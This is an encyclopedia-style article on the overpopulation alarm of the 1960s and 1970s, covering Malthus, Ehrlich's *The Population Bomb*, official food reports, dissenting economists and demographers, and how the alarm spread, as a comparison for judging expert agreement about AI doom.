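# The overpopulation alarm of the 1960s and 1970s as a comparison for AI doom

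## What is the overpopulation comparison?

The overpopulation comparison likens warnings of disaster from artificial intelligence to the overpopulation alarm of the 1960s and 1970s. In those decades many prominent scientists, foundations and governments feared that the world's population would soon outgrow its food supply, and some forecast hundreds of millions of famine deaths within a decade. Deaths on that scale did not occur. Some people who doubt that AI threatens humanity now cite the episode as a reason to discount present warnings. They point out that distinguished people again agree about a catastrophe, and argue that this agreement may be as unreliable as it was then.

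The older belief is called neo-Malthusianism. It is the twentieth-century revival of the English clergyman Thomas Malthus's claim that population tends to outgrow its food and resources. His version is still the easiest way to see how the argument works.

### Malthus's argument

In *An Essay on the Principle of Population* (1798), Malthus compared geometric growth in population with arithmetic growth in food. A quantity grows geometrically, or exponentially, when it multiplies by the same factor in every period, and arithmetically, or linearly, when it gains the same amount in every period. Malthus took his rate of population growth from the United States, where land was plentiful, couples married early and the population had doubled in 25 years. For food, he assumed that Britain could increase its harvest every 25 years by as much as it produced in 1798, which he thought was far too generous.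 His example began with seven million people in Britain and just enough food for them.

| Years from the start | Population (millions) | People the harvest can feed (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | 7 |
| 25 | 14 | 14 |
| 50 | 28 | 21 |
| 75 | 56 | 28 |
| 100 | 112 | 35 |

Malthus estimated that 77 million people in Britain would have nothing to eat after a century, and that the ratio of population to food for the whole world would be 512 to 10 after 225 years.

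Malthus knew that those 77 million people could never exist, because there would be no food for them. His table shows how strongly population growth has to be checked. *Human Carrying Capacity and Human Health* describes his "positive checks", such as disease, famine and war, and his "preventive checks", by which he meant restrictions on marriage. In ordinary times he expected a slow cycle. As the population grows, wages fall and food becomes more expensive, so the poor put off marrying. Cheap labour then encourages farmers to plough new land and improve the old, the food supply catches up with the population, and the cycle begins again. This theory explains why the poor stay poor but includes no dates, which the forecasters of the 1960s added.

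ACOUP's *Fireside Friday, September 19, 2025 (On the Use and Abuse of Malthus)* (2025), a blog post by a historian of Rome, grants that Malthus's conclusion follows from his two growth rates, given unlimited time. The historian disputes the premises. Malthus was writing just as Britain entered a period of unusually fast growth, and he assumed it would continue forever. Harvests also need not grow in fixed steps, because better techniques, trade and investment can raise output per person. The disagreement is therefore a factual one about how fast population and harvests really grow, and for how long.

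In 1968 the population figures looked alarming. The world had about 3.5 billion people, and the total was growing by about 2.1% a year. At that rate a population doubles in ln 2 / ln 1.021 years, or a little over 33. (Dividing 70 by the percentage rate gives a quick estimate.) If the rate had held, the population would have reached seven billion by about 2001. Boston University's teaching text *Population and the Environment* (2025) gives nearly the same figures for 1960 to 1975, with growth of about 2% a year and a doubling time of about 35 years.

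The worry applied even if harvests grew, because food per person would still fall if the population grew faster. Just to keep diets as they were, and many were already poor, food production had to rise as fast as the population, by 2.1% a year, and double by 2001. If harvests had grown by 1.5% a year, food per person would have fallen by about 18% in 33 years. If farmers had instead added the same quantity every year, as Malthus supposed, and that quantity was 2.1% of the 1968 harvest, food per person would have fallen by 15% by the time the population had doubled once, and by 40% by the time it had doubled twice.

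All of this is true only as long as the growth rate holds steady. According to Our World in Data's *Two centuries of rapid global population growth will come to an end* (2023), the rate peaked at 2.3% in 1963 and has since fallen to 0.9%. In 1968 the peak was only five years past, and it is hard to tell a dip of a few years from a lasting decline while it is happening.

### Why the worry was new after 1945

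Large families were nothing new in poor countries. The change was in how many people died.

Demographers describe the change as part of the demographic transition, the passage of a society from high birth and death rates to low ones. Before it begins, births and deaths roughly balance, so the population hardly changes. Bongaarts (2009), in *Human population growth and the demographic transition*, divides the transition into two phases. First, death rates fall while birth rates stay high, and growth speeds up. Later, birth rates fall too, and growth slows. *Summary of the Demographic Background of Problems of Undeveloped Areas*, an early account of the process, estimates that Europe's transition took roughly three hundred years and increased its population about sevenfold. According to that account, birth rates fell later than death rates because having fewer children required people to change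 some of their deepest beliefs, which happens slowly.

After the Second World War, the first phase, a fall in death rates, began in Africa, Asia and Latin America as immunisation and antibiotics, which rich countries had already developed, spread there within years. Birth rates stayed high. According to Bongaarts's figures, the total fertility rate in these regions (the number of children a woman would have at current birth rates) remained at about six through the 1950s. Population growth in Kenya and Uganda later approached 4% a year, enough to double a population in two decades.

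Ceylon, now Sri Lanka, was the standard example. Its crude death rate fell from 20.3 deaths per 1,000 people in 1946 to 14.3 in 1947 (Langford 1996, *Reasons for the decline in mortality in Sri Lanka*). A hypothetical country with 40 births and 20 deaths per 1,000 people each year grows by 2% a year and doubles its population in 35 years. If deaths fall to 14 and births stay at 40, it grows by 2.6% a year and doubles in 27 years.

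Besides the speed of population growth, people worried about what would bring births down. In Europe, people had grown richer as death rates fell, and smaller families had come with the new way of life. A panel of the US National Academy of Sciences, quoted at length in Frederiksen's *Determinants and Consequences of Mortality and Fertility Trends*, observed that death rates in poor countries were now dropping "without regard to economic change". Its outstanding example was insecticide against malaria, which cost no more than 25 cents per person per year. If cheap medicine could cut deaths in a country that was getting no richer, births there might never fall. Rapid population growth would then keep the country poor, which would keep families large. The National Academies' *World Population Problems* (1963) therefore stated that in the long run either the world's birth rate had to come down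 or its death rate had to go back up. This is arithmetically true, but it doesn't establish which would happen, or when.

Harald Frederiksen, a physician in the US Public Health Service, thought in 1966 that the pessimists had misread Ceylon. Deaths had fallen about as steeply in areas with no malaria and no spraying as in sprayed areas, and living standards had been rising at the same time. He also found that districts with lower death rates in the past tended to have lower birth rates later, which suggested that Ceylon was repeating the European sequence. Researchers kept arguing for decades about how much of the fall in deaths was due to the insecticide. The estimates that Langford reviews range from less than a fifth to more than two fifths, and Langford adds that several of them overlook an improvement in the early 1940s, before the spraying started. The cause of the fall matters because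 falling deaths gave more reason to expect smaller families if they came from rising prosperity than if they came from spraying alone.

### The Ehrlichs and *The Population Bomb*

Most people now associate the alarm with *The Population Bomb*, a book published in May 1968. Paul and Anne Ehrlich, a married couple at Stanford University, wrote it together, but only Paul's name went on the cover because the publisher wanted a single author. It was a cheap, quickly written paperback. Readers ignored it at first, according to Smithsonian Magazine, but it went on to sell more than two million copies. The book forecast famine and called for population control. EBSCO's *The Population Bomb Is Published* lists tax penalties for families with more than two children among the book's proposals for the United States.

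Paul Ehrlich became famous along with the book. He talked with Johnny Carson for an hour on the *Tonight Show*, then the best-known talk show on American television, and came back dozens of times. Stanford University's *Biologist and environmentalist Paul Ehrlich has died* (2026) reports that he died on 13 March 2026 at 93 and describes his distinguished scientific career. He and Peter Raven introduced coevolution as an important branch of biology. Coevolution is the idea that interacting species, such as caterpillars and their food plants, drive each other's evolution. Ehrlich belonged to the National Academy of Sciences and won the Crafoord Prize, which the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences gives in fields that the Nobel prizes leave out.

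Ehrlich's career is part of why the comparison has any force. If a crank had written *The Population Bomb*, its failed predictions would not be evidence about how reliable experts are. But Ehrlich mainly studied butterflies, birds and plants, and forecasting harvests in India was far outside that research. Whether he was an expert who was wrong or an expert in another field depends on how narrowly one defines his field.

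### The comparison in steps

The other side of the comparison is AI doom, the view that advanced AI may well cause human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. Someone can hold this view without being certain or predicting a date, for example by putting the chance at one in five and naming no year. Expecting AI to destroy jobs or make fraud easier does not by itself count as AI doom.

People who draw the comparison seldom lay it out in full. Written as premises and a conclusion, it runs roughly like this:

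1. Historical: in the 1960s and 1970s, eminent people agreed that population growth would bring a catastrophe.
2. Historical: they were wrong.
3. Historical: they agreed largely because they had copied one another.
4. About AI: eminent people now agree that AI may bring a catastrophe.
5. About AI: they too may agree largely because they have copied one another.
6. Conclusion: their agreement is weak evidence, and the warnings about AI may be wrong in the same way.

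Records can settle much of the history, such as who said what, when they said it, and what happened afterwards. The claims about AI concern people who are still arguing about an event that nobody has yet observed.

On its own, the comparison shows only that eminent people can agree that a catastrophe is coming and be wrong, which hardly anyone would deny. Combined with the two claims about copying, it supports the stronger conclusion that the number and standing of the people who worry about AI should count for little. That conclusion therefore depends on the difference between two explanations of why people agree.

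Herding is agreement that arises because people copy one another instead of weighing the evidence themselves. For example, a visitor to an unfamiliar town sees two restaurants, one with a few diners and one empty, and picks the one with diners. The next visitor sees a larger crowd there and does the same. Eventually that restaurant is full, and the crowd reflects the taste of the first few diners.

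The rival explanation is that people converge because they see the same evidence. When everyone on a street opens an umbrella within the same minute, they can all be responding to the rain without imitating each other.

Agreement among experts is stronger evidence when they judge independently. Suppose that an expert is one and a half times as likely to raise an alarm when a danger is real as when it is not. If ten such experts judge independently and all raise the alarm, the odds that the danger is real go up by a factor of 1.5^10, or about 58. If nine of the ten simply repeated the first, the odds go up by a factor of only 1.5, but an outsider would see ten experts raising the alarm in both cases.

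Shared evidence usually falls somewhere in between, because ten people who read the same misleading figures will all be misled. For the same reason, a mistaken consensus does not prove herding. In principle, everyone who feared famine in 1968 could have done the doubling calculation alone, from sound population figures, and made the same bad guess about harvests. Showing that they copied one another requires evidence about who read and relied on whom.

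Dismissing a belief because people copied it is a debunking argument, which discounts a belief by explaining how people came to hold it, without showing that it is false. If a man believes his neighbour is a thief because of a rumour, and the rumour turns out to have been started by the neighbour's business rival, he loses his reason for the belief. The neighbour may still be a thief, though, and any silver missing from the man's house still needs explaining. Likewise, proof of copying would mean that the number of eminent people worried about AI could no longer be cited as evidence of danger, but any argument they give for the danger itself would still need an answer.

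## What did experts predict, and how far did they agree?

Between 1960 and 1975, people who worried about population made claims of very different strength. Some predicted how many people would die and in which decade. Others warned of hunger unless governments acted, and many claimed only that rapid population growth kept poor countries poor. A dated prediction is wrong if the outcome hasn't happened by the stated time. A conditional warning, which forecasts harm unless somebody takes a stated action, is much harder to score, because if the harm doesn't happen, people may have prevented it by acting, or it may never have been coming.

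### Famine by a date

On the first page of *The Population Bomb*, Ehrlich (1968) made his strongest prediction, that in the 1970s "hundreds of millions of people are going to starve to ..." whatever crash programmes anyone began. He thought at least three and a half million people were already starving to death each year. Even 200 million deaths over ten years would average 20 million a year, nearly six times as many. That would add about five deaths per 1,000 people to the world's crude death rate, a rise too large for poor record-keeping to hide.

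Ehrlich meant by his remark about crash programmes that a substantial rise in the world death rate was now unavoidable. In the same paragraph he allowed that more food production could save many lives, but he thought it would only postpone disaster unless births fell as well. He saw famine as certain but believed that people's actions could affect its size.

In later chapters, Ehrlich was more cautious and admitted that the scale of the famines was hard to guess. If the pessimists were right, he wrote, massive famines would come "possibly in the early 1970's, certainly by the early 1980's". If the optimists, whom the prologue does not mention, were right, the existing level of misery would last for perhaps two more decades. He judged that most of the evidence so far favoured the pessimists and that governments should plan as if they were correct.

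Ehrlich's evidence came mainly from recent harvests. By his account, food production in poor countries had kept up with population until about 1958 and then fallen behind. Crops failed in 1965 and 1966. In 1966 the world gained some 70 million people with no matching gain in food, so the average person had 2% less to eat. The United States shipped a quarter of its wheat crop to India that year. Harvests in 1967 looked likely to give 5 or 6% more food per person than in 1966. Ehrlich attributed this largely to good weather and noted that food per person would still be below its 1964 level. That was fair, but bad weather had also helped cause the shortfall, and less than ten years of harvests, ending in two failures and a recovery, are weak evidence for a forecast about the next ten.

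The test case was India, whose government hoped to grow all its own food by 1971. Ehrlich called this a fantasy and said he had "yet to meet anyone familiar with the situation" who believed it. One of the experts he quoted, Raymond Ewell, thought India could feed another 200 million people by 2000, and perhaps by 1990, but not by 1980. Another, Louis Bean, gave odds of two to one that Indian grain production would stay between 88 and 96 million tons for two or three years.

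Ehrlich considered the new high-yielding wheat and rice the most promising way to reduce the coming famines. He cited an estimate by Lester Brown, a US agricultural official, that farmers had planted 16 million acres of the new grains in 1967–68 and might double that within a year. Brown hoped for an agricultural revolution in Asia. Ehrlich wrote that he hoped Brown was right, but he worried that nobody yet knew how well the new varieties would resist pests, and he advised planning on the gloomier estimates until the seeds had been proven.

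The book also contains three scenarios, which Ehrlich called "just possibilities, not predictions". In one, a war between the United States and China that breaks out amid famine and food riots kills more than 100 million Americans. In another, a nuclear war in 1980 makes the northern two-thirds of the Earth uninhabitable. In the most optimistic, the United States stops sending food to India and Egypt, the Pope blesses contraception and abortion, and rich countries plan to rebuild selected regions from 1985, when most of the dying would be over. Perhaps half a billion people still starve. (Ehrlich called this a fifth of the world's population, though it was about a seventh.) He said that none of the scenarios would come true as stated, so it would be unfair to score them as forecasts. That caveat doesn't apply to the prologue, which he wrote as a plain statement of what would happen.

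In a short last chapter, Ehrlich considered the chance that he was wrong and compared his position to Pascal's wager, the argument that believing in God is the safe bet because a mistaken believer loses nothing. He reasoned that if the alarm proved false, people would still be better fed, better housed and happier. This overlooks the people who would have suffered or died needlessly under some of his own proposals if the forecast was wrong. He wanted the United States to press India to sterilise every man with three or more children, and to stop sending food to countries it could not save.

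His idea of withholding food came from *Famine 1975!*, a 1967 best-seller by the brothers William Paddock, a plant pathologist, and Paul Paddock, a former diplomat. They expected a "Time of Famines" to be seriously in evidence by 1975, with food crises in several countries. They argued that populations in poor countries were exploding while farming there stood still, and that these countries would depend on charity because they could not pay for all the food they would need. They thought only wheat would matter for relief. Only four countries grew much of it to spare, and of these only the United States had a history of giving it away. Even at full production the United States could not feed everyone, so it would have to choose which countries to help.

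The Paddocks proposed deciding which countries should get American food by triage, the practice by which army doctors with too many casualties sort them and treat those whom treatment can save. Some countries would manage without the food, and the Paddocks thought Libya, with its oil, was probably one of them. Others, such as West Pakistan, might become self-sufficient if they received food aid in the meantime. The Paddocks considered a last group, including India and Egypt, beyond help and thought it should get nothing. Ehrlich thought there was "no rational choice except to adopt some form" of this plan.

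The Paddocks' argument depends almost entirely on the claim that farming in poor countries was not improving. If harvests there could rise quickly, the United States would not have to choose which countries to feed. The policy could also have made the forecast come true, since ending wheat shipments to a country because famine was expected there would have made famine more likely.

### Warnings with conditions attached

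Official bodies were alarmed too, but they wrote differently. The National Academy of Sciences (1963) set up a panel of eight under the biologist William McElroy that included the Princeton demographer Ansley Coale. The Population Council, a private body that paid for family planning programmes abroad, gave money for the work, and two of the panellists worked there. In his introduction to the panel's report, the academy's president, Frederick Seitz, called uncontrolled population growth one of the most critical issues of the time.

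The remedies were mild by comparison. In its conclusions, the National Academy of Sciences asked for voluntary family planning, more graduate places in demography, bigger laboratories for studying human reproduction, training for people to run family planning programmes, and international cooperation. The panel also wanted a concentrated effort of five to seven years to improve contraceptives. The conclusions contain no other timetable and do not forecast a famine. The panel admitted that "large areas of the problem remain obscure".

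President Johnson asked for a study of the world food problem in February 1966, during India's bad harvests. A panel of the President's Science Advisory Committee, a group of scientists who advised the White House, produced the three-volume report *The World Food Problem*. Hornig (1967) gave Johnson its four basic conclusions in *Letter From the President's Special Assistant for Science and Technology (Hornig)*. The problem would require a "massive, long-range, innovative effort unprecedented in human history". Solving it after 1985 meant starting population control at once, while for the immediate future the food supply was critical. Food depended on agricultural development, and that depended on the growth of the whole economy. The solution would therefore need the entire American foreign aid programme, working with other countries.

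The report's 1985 date is a planning horizon. Preventing births in 1968 would hardly change the number of adults to feed before the mid-1980s, so population control could help only after that, and until then efforts had to focus on growing food. But readers can easily mistake such a date for a deadline. Science News' *World Food Supply Faces 20-Year Deadline* (1967) appeared two weeks after the White House released the report, although its headline does not mention the committee.

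Schmitt (1970) worked through all three volumes in *World Food*, a review published by a Californian fisheries programme. He placed them in a "realistic middle ground" between the alarm of the Paddocks and of Ehrlich's *The Population Bomb*, and the optimism of many food specialists. He attributed famine dates to the alarmists and to the US Department of Agriculture, but none to the committee. His review is useful because it shows how a scientist outside the dispute saw the range of opinion at the time.

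The committee and Ehrlich also disagreed over facts, including whether farmers could plough much more land. Ehrlich's answer was "a most definite no". He argued that people had left land unfarmed for good reasons, such as bad soil or lack of water, and that many tropical soils would turn to something like rock once cleared. The committee estimated that the world had 7.88 billion acres of potentially arable land, more than twice the 3.43 billion under cultivation. Schmitt accepted the higher figure but conceded that nobody had fully mastered farming rainforest soils.

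The committee said that poor countries would have to raise food production by 4% a year for twenty years, more than doubling it, to reach minimum standards of nutrition. Schmitt compared this with an average rise of 0.3% a year in beef, maize and rice in 22 poor countries between 1935 and 1962, and concluded that growth had to become more than ten times as fast. Government economists who measured grain and food production more broadly thought that nearly doubling the usual growth rate would be enough. Whether the task looked hopeless or only very hard depended a good deal on which past growth rate one took as normal.

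### What the agricultural economists expected

Those government economists worked at the US Department of Agriculture. Abel and Rojko (1967) projected world grain supply and demand to 1980 in *World Food Situation, Prospects for World Grain Production, Consumption, and Trade*. They used grain because most human food comes from it, directly or through animals. They asked how much grain the poor importing countries would need to buy or receive if their harvests grew at different rates, and how much the rest of the world could supply.

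| Grain harvests in poor importing countries | Imports they would need in 1980 (million tonnes) | World grain surplus in 1980 (million tonnes) |
|---|---|---|
| Grow as in the past | 54–58 | about 30 |
| Grow moderately faster | 52 | between 30 and 60 |
| Speed up to 4% a year by 1975 | about 29 | about 60 |

Every row shows a surplus, assuming that American farmers harvested 186 million acres of grain, up from about 165 million in 1967. Abel and Rojko concluded that the world would probably still have spare capacity in 1980, and that any shortages would come from how food and farmland were distributed among countries.

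Abel and Rojko's forecast was much less dire than the Paddocks', but it still implied widespread undernourishment despite a world food surplus. Surplus grain in Kansas does not feed a family in Bihar that cannot buy it. Average diets in the poor countries would reach the minimum standard for calories by 1980 only in the scenario in the bottom row, which Abel and Rojko considered "most unlikely".

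Abel and Rojko also explained why the outlook had seemed worse in earlier studies. Some of these had measured food shortages against what people ought to eat, which is more than poor people can afford to buy, and had then compared those shortages with the production of the United States alone. They noted that the same comparison would give a similar answer with the new figures. Schmitt may have credited the same department with a forecast of worldwide famine in the 1980s by mistaking the year when American grain would no longer cover a nutritional target for a year when people would starve.

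University economists gave another reason to expect harvests to rise. Theodore Schultz of the University of Chicago had argued in *Transforming Traditional Agriculture* (1964) that poor farmers made good use of what they had and would adopt better methods if these were profitable. His colleague D. Gale Johnson applied similar reasoning to the food crisis of the early 1970s, when grain prices rose sharply. In 1975 he argued that poor countries' food supplies could improve if governments invested in research and stopped holding down the prices farmers received. Schmitt reported a case that fits this view, in which farmers in Pakistan had paid $1,500 to $2,000 each for irrigation wells because the wells earned back their cost in about two years.

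### Economists who doubted the theory

Other dissenters disputed the assumption that more people must mean less food or income per person. In *The Conditions of Agricultural Growth* (1965), the Danish economist Ester Boserup argued that population growth makes people farm differently and so raises the food supply. This reversed Malthus's view that the food supply determines the size of the population.

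Boserup argued that growing populations produce more food by shortening the fallow, the time farmers leave land to recover. Where land is plentiful, a village may clear a patch of forest, crop it for two years and then leave it for twenty, so only one-eleventh of its land carries crops at any time. If the village grows, people return to each patch sooner, and eventually they crop every field every year. If yields per field hold up, the same land then produces eleven times as much food. Keeping yields up takes more work, including manuring, weeding, ploughing and sometimes irrigation, so, in her view, people do not adopt these methods until they need them, even when they know about them.

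A traveller who sees long fallows may wrongly conclude that the land is producing all it can. Calculations that took current farming methods as fixed had this weakness. But Boserup's theory mainly described changes over generations, and under it people might work longer hours for each sack of grain. It didn't settle whether such changes could keep up with a population that doubled in 25 years, and the famine forecasts depended on that.

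Colin Clark, who directed an institute of agricultural economics at Oxford, calculated in *Population Growth and Land Use* (1967) that the Earth could feed 47 billion people on an American diet, or 157 billion on a much plainer Japanese one. He also rejected the common claim that most of humanity went hungry. His totals assumed good farming on all suitable land. They are relevant to whether the world was close to a physical limit, but were of very little use for predicting India's harvest in 1975.

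Simon Kuznets, who won the Nobel prize in economics in 1971, examined whether rapid population growth held back economic growth. If it did, countries with faster-growing populations should have shown slower growth in income per person. In work published in 1967, he found no clear tendency of this kind. He had also pointed out that a larger population contains more people who can discover something useful. A missing correlation is weak evidence by itself, because a country's population may grow fast for the same reasons that its economy does, such as better health. Still, the finding was a reason to doubt that the harm was obvious.

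### Natural scientists and demographers

People who cite the alarm as an expert consensus seldom say which experts they mean. *Environmental Malthusianism and demography* (Merchant, 2022) uses archives and interviews to trace the relationship between two groups that historians often lump together. The first group, mostly natural scientists, believed that population growth was ruining the environment. The second group were demographers, the social scientists who study births, deaths and migration.

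The disagreement began in the 1920s. The biologists Raymond Pearl and Edward East and the statisticians Louis Dublin and Alfred Lotka agreed that American population growth had slowed. Pearl and East thought this showed that the population was nearing the limit of its resources, as Malthus's theory implied, while Dublin and Lotka thought the country might soon have too few people. Each pair interpreted the same figures to fit the theory it already held, and each theory also suited the pair's views on immigration, which Pearl and East wanted to restrict.

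By the 1950s most demographers worried about overpopulation, but they meant a population growing faster than its country's economy, whereas Ehrlich meant too many people for the Earth's resources. The demographers' most influential study, published by Ansley Coale and Edgar Hoover in 1958, simulated India's economy and found that income per person would be 40% higher after thirty years if the birth rate fell by half. Merchant objects that the study's initial assumptions entirely determined this result. Even if the result was right, it described only a lost opportunity, because income per person also rose in the high-birth case, though more slowly.

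When *The Population Bomb* appeared, leading demographers criticised it, mostly among themselves. Coale used his 1968 presidential address to the Population Association of America, the demographers' professional society, to argue against a campaign for fewer births in the United States. He complained that it had become fashionable to blame almost every national failure on population growth. At the association's 1970 meeting, Frank Notestein, a founder of the Population Council, showed that pollution had grown much faster than population. Philip Hauser of the University of Chicago called the population explosion "a smoke screen" that hid problems such as slums and racism. Ehrlich knew about the hostility, and wrote to an ally in 1969 that the Population Council's leaders hated his guts.

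The main exception was Kingsley Davis, a prominent demographer at Berkeley. In 1967 Davis argued that voluntary family planning would never slow population growth fast enough, because it let couples have as many children as they wanted, and they wanted many. Ehrlich relied on him heavily. When the National Academy of Sciences' population committee wrote a letter defending family planning against Davis, Ehrlich called it "pompous" and complained that the committee did not include a single competent ecologist. Ehrlich later added that the committee's chairman, McElroy, had told him in conversation that he agreed with Davis almost completely.

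The other demographers kept their criticism quiet because public fear of population growth also won support for their own programmes, according to Merchant and Grace (2024) in *Attending to history in climate change–demography research*. Demographers wanted money for research and for family planning abroad, and a public quarrel would have put both at risk. As a result, a newspaper reader in 1970 saw much more agreement than there was.

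Merchant's history, however, doesn't show how likely most demographers thought a famine by 1975 was. Most of the criticisms it records concern pollution, the population of the United States, or compulsory limits on births, and a demographer could reject Ehrlich on all of these and still fear hunger in India. Merchant, who is as critical of the demographers' programmes as of Ehrlich's, does show that the two groups disagreed about what the problem was and what to do about it, so demographers did not generally endorse *The Population Bomb*.

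One demographer, Donald Bogue of the University of Chicago, directly contradicted the alarm in "The End of the Population Explosion," published in *The Public Interest* in 1967. He expected the world's growth rate to fall every year from about 1965 and to come close to zero by 2000. He argued that surveys showed couples in poor countries were willing to have smaller families, governments had begun to support family planning, contraceptives were improving, and death rates could not keep falling as fast as they had. Ehrlich, without naming anyone, mocked the "professional optimists" who took every dip in the birth rate as a sign that the population explosion was ending. He compared them to someone who thinks spring is coming because 22 December is two degrees warmer than the day before.

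Dissenters could be overconfident too. Bogue was right that population growth would slow, but far off on when it would stop, since it is still nearly 1% a year.

The natural scientists were not unanimous either. Barry Commoner, a biologist and one of the best-known American environmentalists, agreed with Ehrlich that pollution was a crisis but disagreed about its cause. His book *The Closing Circle* (1971) compared the growth of pollution and population in the United States since the Second World War. The population had grown by about 40%, while many pollutants had increased several times over. If a pollutant increases fivefold while the population grows by 40%, the amount per person rises to more than three and a half times its earlier level, and population growth cannot explain that rise. Commoner blamed new production methods, such as the replacement of soap by detergent, and, according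 to Merchant, rising consumption per person.

Commoner held that poverty kept birth rates high in poor countries, and that sharing wealth would lower them without the compulsion that Ehrlich was prepared to accept. His argument was not about harvests. It mattered because he belonged to the environmental movement, so nobody could attribute it to indifference to nature.

### Did demographers agree "almost unanimously"?

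The most sweeping claim of agreement came in 1970, when Peter Gunter, a professor at North Texas State University, wrote in *The Living Wilderness* that demographers agreed "almost unanimously" on a timetable for famine. Widespread famines would begin in India by 1975, spread to all of India, Pakistan, China, the Near East and Africa by 1990, and reach the whole world except Western Europe, North America and Australia by 2000. Collections of failed predictions often reprint the passage, sometimes as proof of what the experts believed.

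Gunter's statement is poor evidence of what demographers believed, because he was a philosopher reporting other people's opinions. The demographers whose views from those years are on record do not fit his description. Bogue had forecast the end of the population explosion in print three years earlier. Coale, Notestein and Hauser were attacking the alarm at professional meetings, and Coale's model projected that India would grow richer. Davis comes closest, but his 1967 argument was about why family planning would fail. The timetable reads much more like an extension of the Paddocks' book than a conclusion demographers had reached together.

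No poll from the period seems to exist that asked demographers or agricultural economists whether they expected mass famine, or when, and Merchant's history of the field mentions none. Anyone who puts a percentage on expert agreement in 1970 is therefore guessing, including anyone who says that most experts rejected Ehrlich. The surviving evidence consists of books, official reports, speeches and letters by people who were prominent enough to leave them. Declarations, including one signed by Nobel laureates, list only those who were willing to sign.

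### Common ground and disputed ground

Experts in different disciplines did share some beliefs, including that hunger was already vast. Ehrlich wrote that everyone agreed that at least half the world was underfed or badly fed. Mosher, who ran the Agricultural Development Council and was not an alarmist of Ehrlich's kind, put the share at well over half in *World Food Problems and Prospects* and added that there would be twice as many people a generation later. Mosher thought food production was growing barely fast enough. In a 1967 speech to Congress, quoted in *The War Against Hunger*, President Johnson said that after peace, the greatest challenge to humanity was "the race between food supply and population increase".

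Most of these people also thought that population growth in poor countries had to slow eventually, and that farm output had to rise a lot in the meantime. West (1976), who by then headed the research service for which Abel and Rojko had made their projections, wrote that the earth could feed its people in the long run "only if population growth is curtailed", and that producing more food would "buy time". This was probably the ordinary official view, and Clark, Kuznets and Boserup were unusual in questioning it.

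Beyond that, experts agreed much less. The Paddocks and Ehrlich thought that mass famine would arrive within about a decade, while the Department of Agriculture's economists projected a grain surplus for the same period. Very few people argued in public that the United States should leave India to starve, and most leading demographers opposed compulsory limits on births. The claim that critics now quote most, that hundreds of millions would die in the 1970s whatever anybody did, came from a best-selling book and its admirers. It does not appear in the academy's 1963 conclusions or in those that Hornig sent to the president in 1967. Many eminent people in the 1960s feared serious and growing hunger, but the surviving evidence suggests that they did not agree on Ehrlich's forecast.

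## How did the alarm spread?

When *The Population Bomb* appeared in 1968, popular authors had been making its central claim for twenty years, and some of the vocabulary was even older. Merchant found the phrase "population explosion" in Guy Irving Burch's writings from 1937, when demographers feared that the American population would soon shrink. Burch, who was not a scientist, had founded the Population Reference Bureau to explain population research to the public. He was also a eugenicist, someone who wants to improve human heredity by influencing who has children, and he hoped that fear of crowding would keep Americans supporting immigration restrictions.

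In 1945, *Population Roads to Peace or War*, by Burch and the sociologist Elmer Pendell, put the largest population the Earth could support at 2.5 billion. According to Merchant, they got that number by misreading some technical experts, who had said in 1940 that the Earth could provide for everyone then alive and that people starved because of poor distribution. Burch and Pendell took the population at that time, which they put at about 2.5 billion, as the maximum. The biologist Edward East, whose work they cited, had calculated a limit of 5.2 billion.

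### Vogt and Osborn

Burch and Pendell had few readers among demographers, but two writers with a much larger public drew on their book. William Vogt, an ornithologist who had studied land and population in Latin America for the Pan American Union, published *Road to Survival* in 1948. Fairfield Osborn, a retired businessman and president of the New York Zoological Society, published *Our Plundered Planet* the same year. Both men argued that people were ruining the soil by overgrazing, felling forests and farming carelessly, and that growing numbers were the main cause. Unlike Osborn, Vogt also wanted to withhold food aid and public health measures from poor countries so that more people there would die.

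*The Post War Intellectual Roots of the Population Bomb* (Desrochers and Hoffbauer 2009), a history hostile to both Vogt and Osborn, collects evidence of how widely their books were read. *Reader's Digest* condensed Vogt's book, which by one estimate had between 20 and 30 million readers. Osborn's was reprinted eight times in its first year. Colleges made both books required reading. The economist Erich Zimmermann wrote in 1951 that experts had already said almost everything in the books, but that nobody had put it together into a single picture before.

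Specialists objected at once. Time magazine reported that "real scientists take a dim view" of Vogt's book, and demographers devoted a dinner session of their 1949 annual meeting to criticising Vogt and Osborn, according to Merchant and Grace. Few people who bought the books would have heard the criticism made at that session.

Paul Ehrlich read Vogt as a student at the University of Pennsylvania, where he shared a house with friends who passed *Road to Survival* around, according to Smithsonian magazine's *The Book That Incited a Worldwide Fear of Overpopulation*. He also heard Vogt lecture. The influence is unusually well documented because Ehrlich acknowledged it, though Desrochers and Hoffbauer point out that the bibliography of *The Population Bomb* lists Osborn's book and not Vogt's. Ehrlich took from Vogt the general argument that a species which exhausts its resources crashes, and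 that humans are no exception. This fitted what he had seen as a young collector, when insecticide and new suburbs were destroying his butterflies. Neither the argument nor his experience with butterflies was evidence about wheat yields in India, and he got his harvest figures later, from other people.

Vogt and Osborn also worked through organisations. Vogt was national director of the Planned Parenthood Federation of America, the country's main birth control organisation, from 1951 to 1962. Osborn founded the Conservation Foundation in 1948, and in the 1950s both men used it to try to slow population growth in poor countries.

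### Hugh Moore's pamphlet

Vogt's book also inspired Hugh Moore, who had made his money from Dixie paper cups. Moore had set up a fund in 1944 to promote world peace, and he came to believe that an overpopulated, underfed world could not be peaceful. In 1954 the fund published a 22-page pamphlet called *The Population Bomb!*, which it mailed out. Desrochers and Hoffbauer count thirteen editions and nearly 1.5 million copies by 1967. A note in Ehrlich's book, which credits the pamphlet for the book's title, puts the number of copies at more than two million.

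Moore, a businessman, added little to the evidence, but his title caught on quickly. Robert Cook, who had succeeded Burch at the Population Reference Bureau, used it for an article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in 1956. In 1957, three years after Moore's title appeared, *Science* printed an address in which the Stanford chemist J. Murray Luck discussed the population bomb. The metaphor changed the claim a little by suggesting a sudden explosion, although a population that doubles in 35 years grows gradually.

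Writers disagree about who coined the companion phrase "population explosion". Penn Libraries' *Hugh Moore Fund Collection* credits Moore. Climate & Capitalism's *Biology's Bomb* (2011), an article about Cold War school textbooks, credits the botanist Karl Sax, who used the phrase as the title of a 1956 pamphlet for the Foreign Policy Association. Merchant dates Burch's use of it about twenty years earlier than either man's. The phrase was on the cover of *Time* by January 1960.

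### What the foundations paid for

John D. Rockefeller III thought Moore's pamphlet was a mistake that would cause panic. Rockefeller, who had founded the Population Council in 1952, preferred to work through universities and governments. Moore paid for publicity, while the Council and large foundations such as the Ford Foundation and the Rockefeller Foundation paid mainly for research, training and advice.

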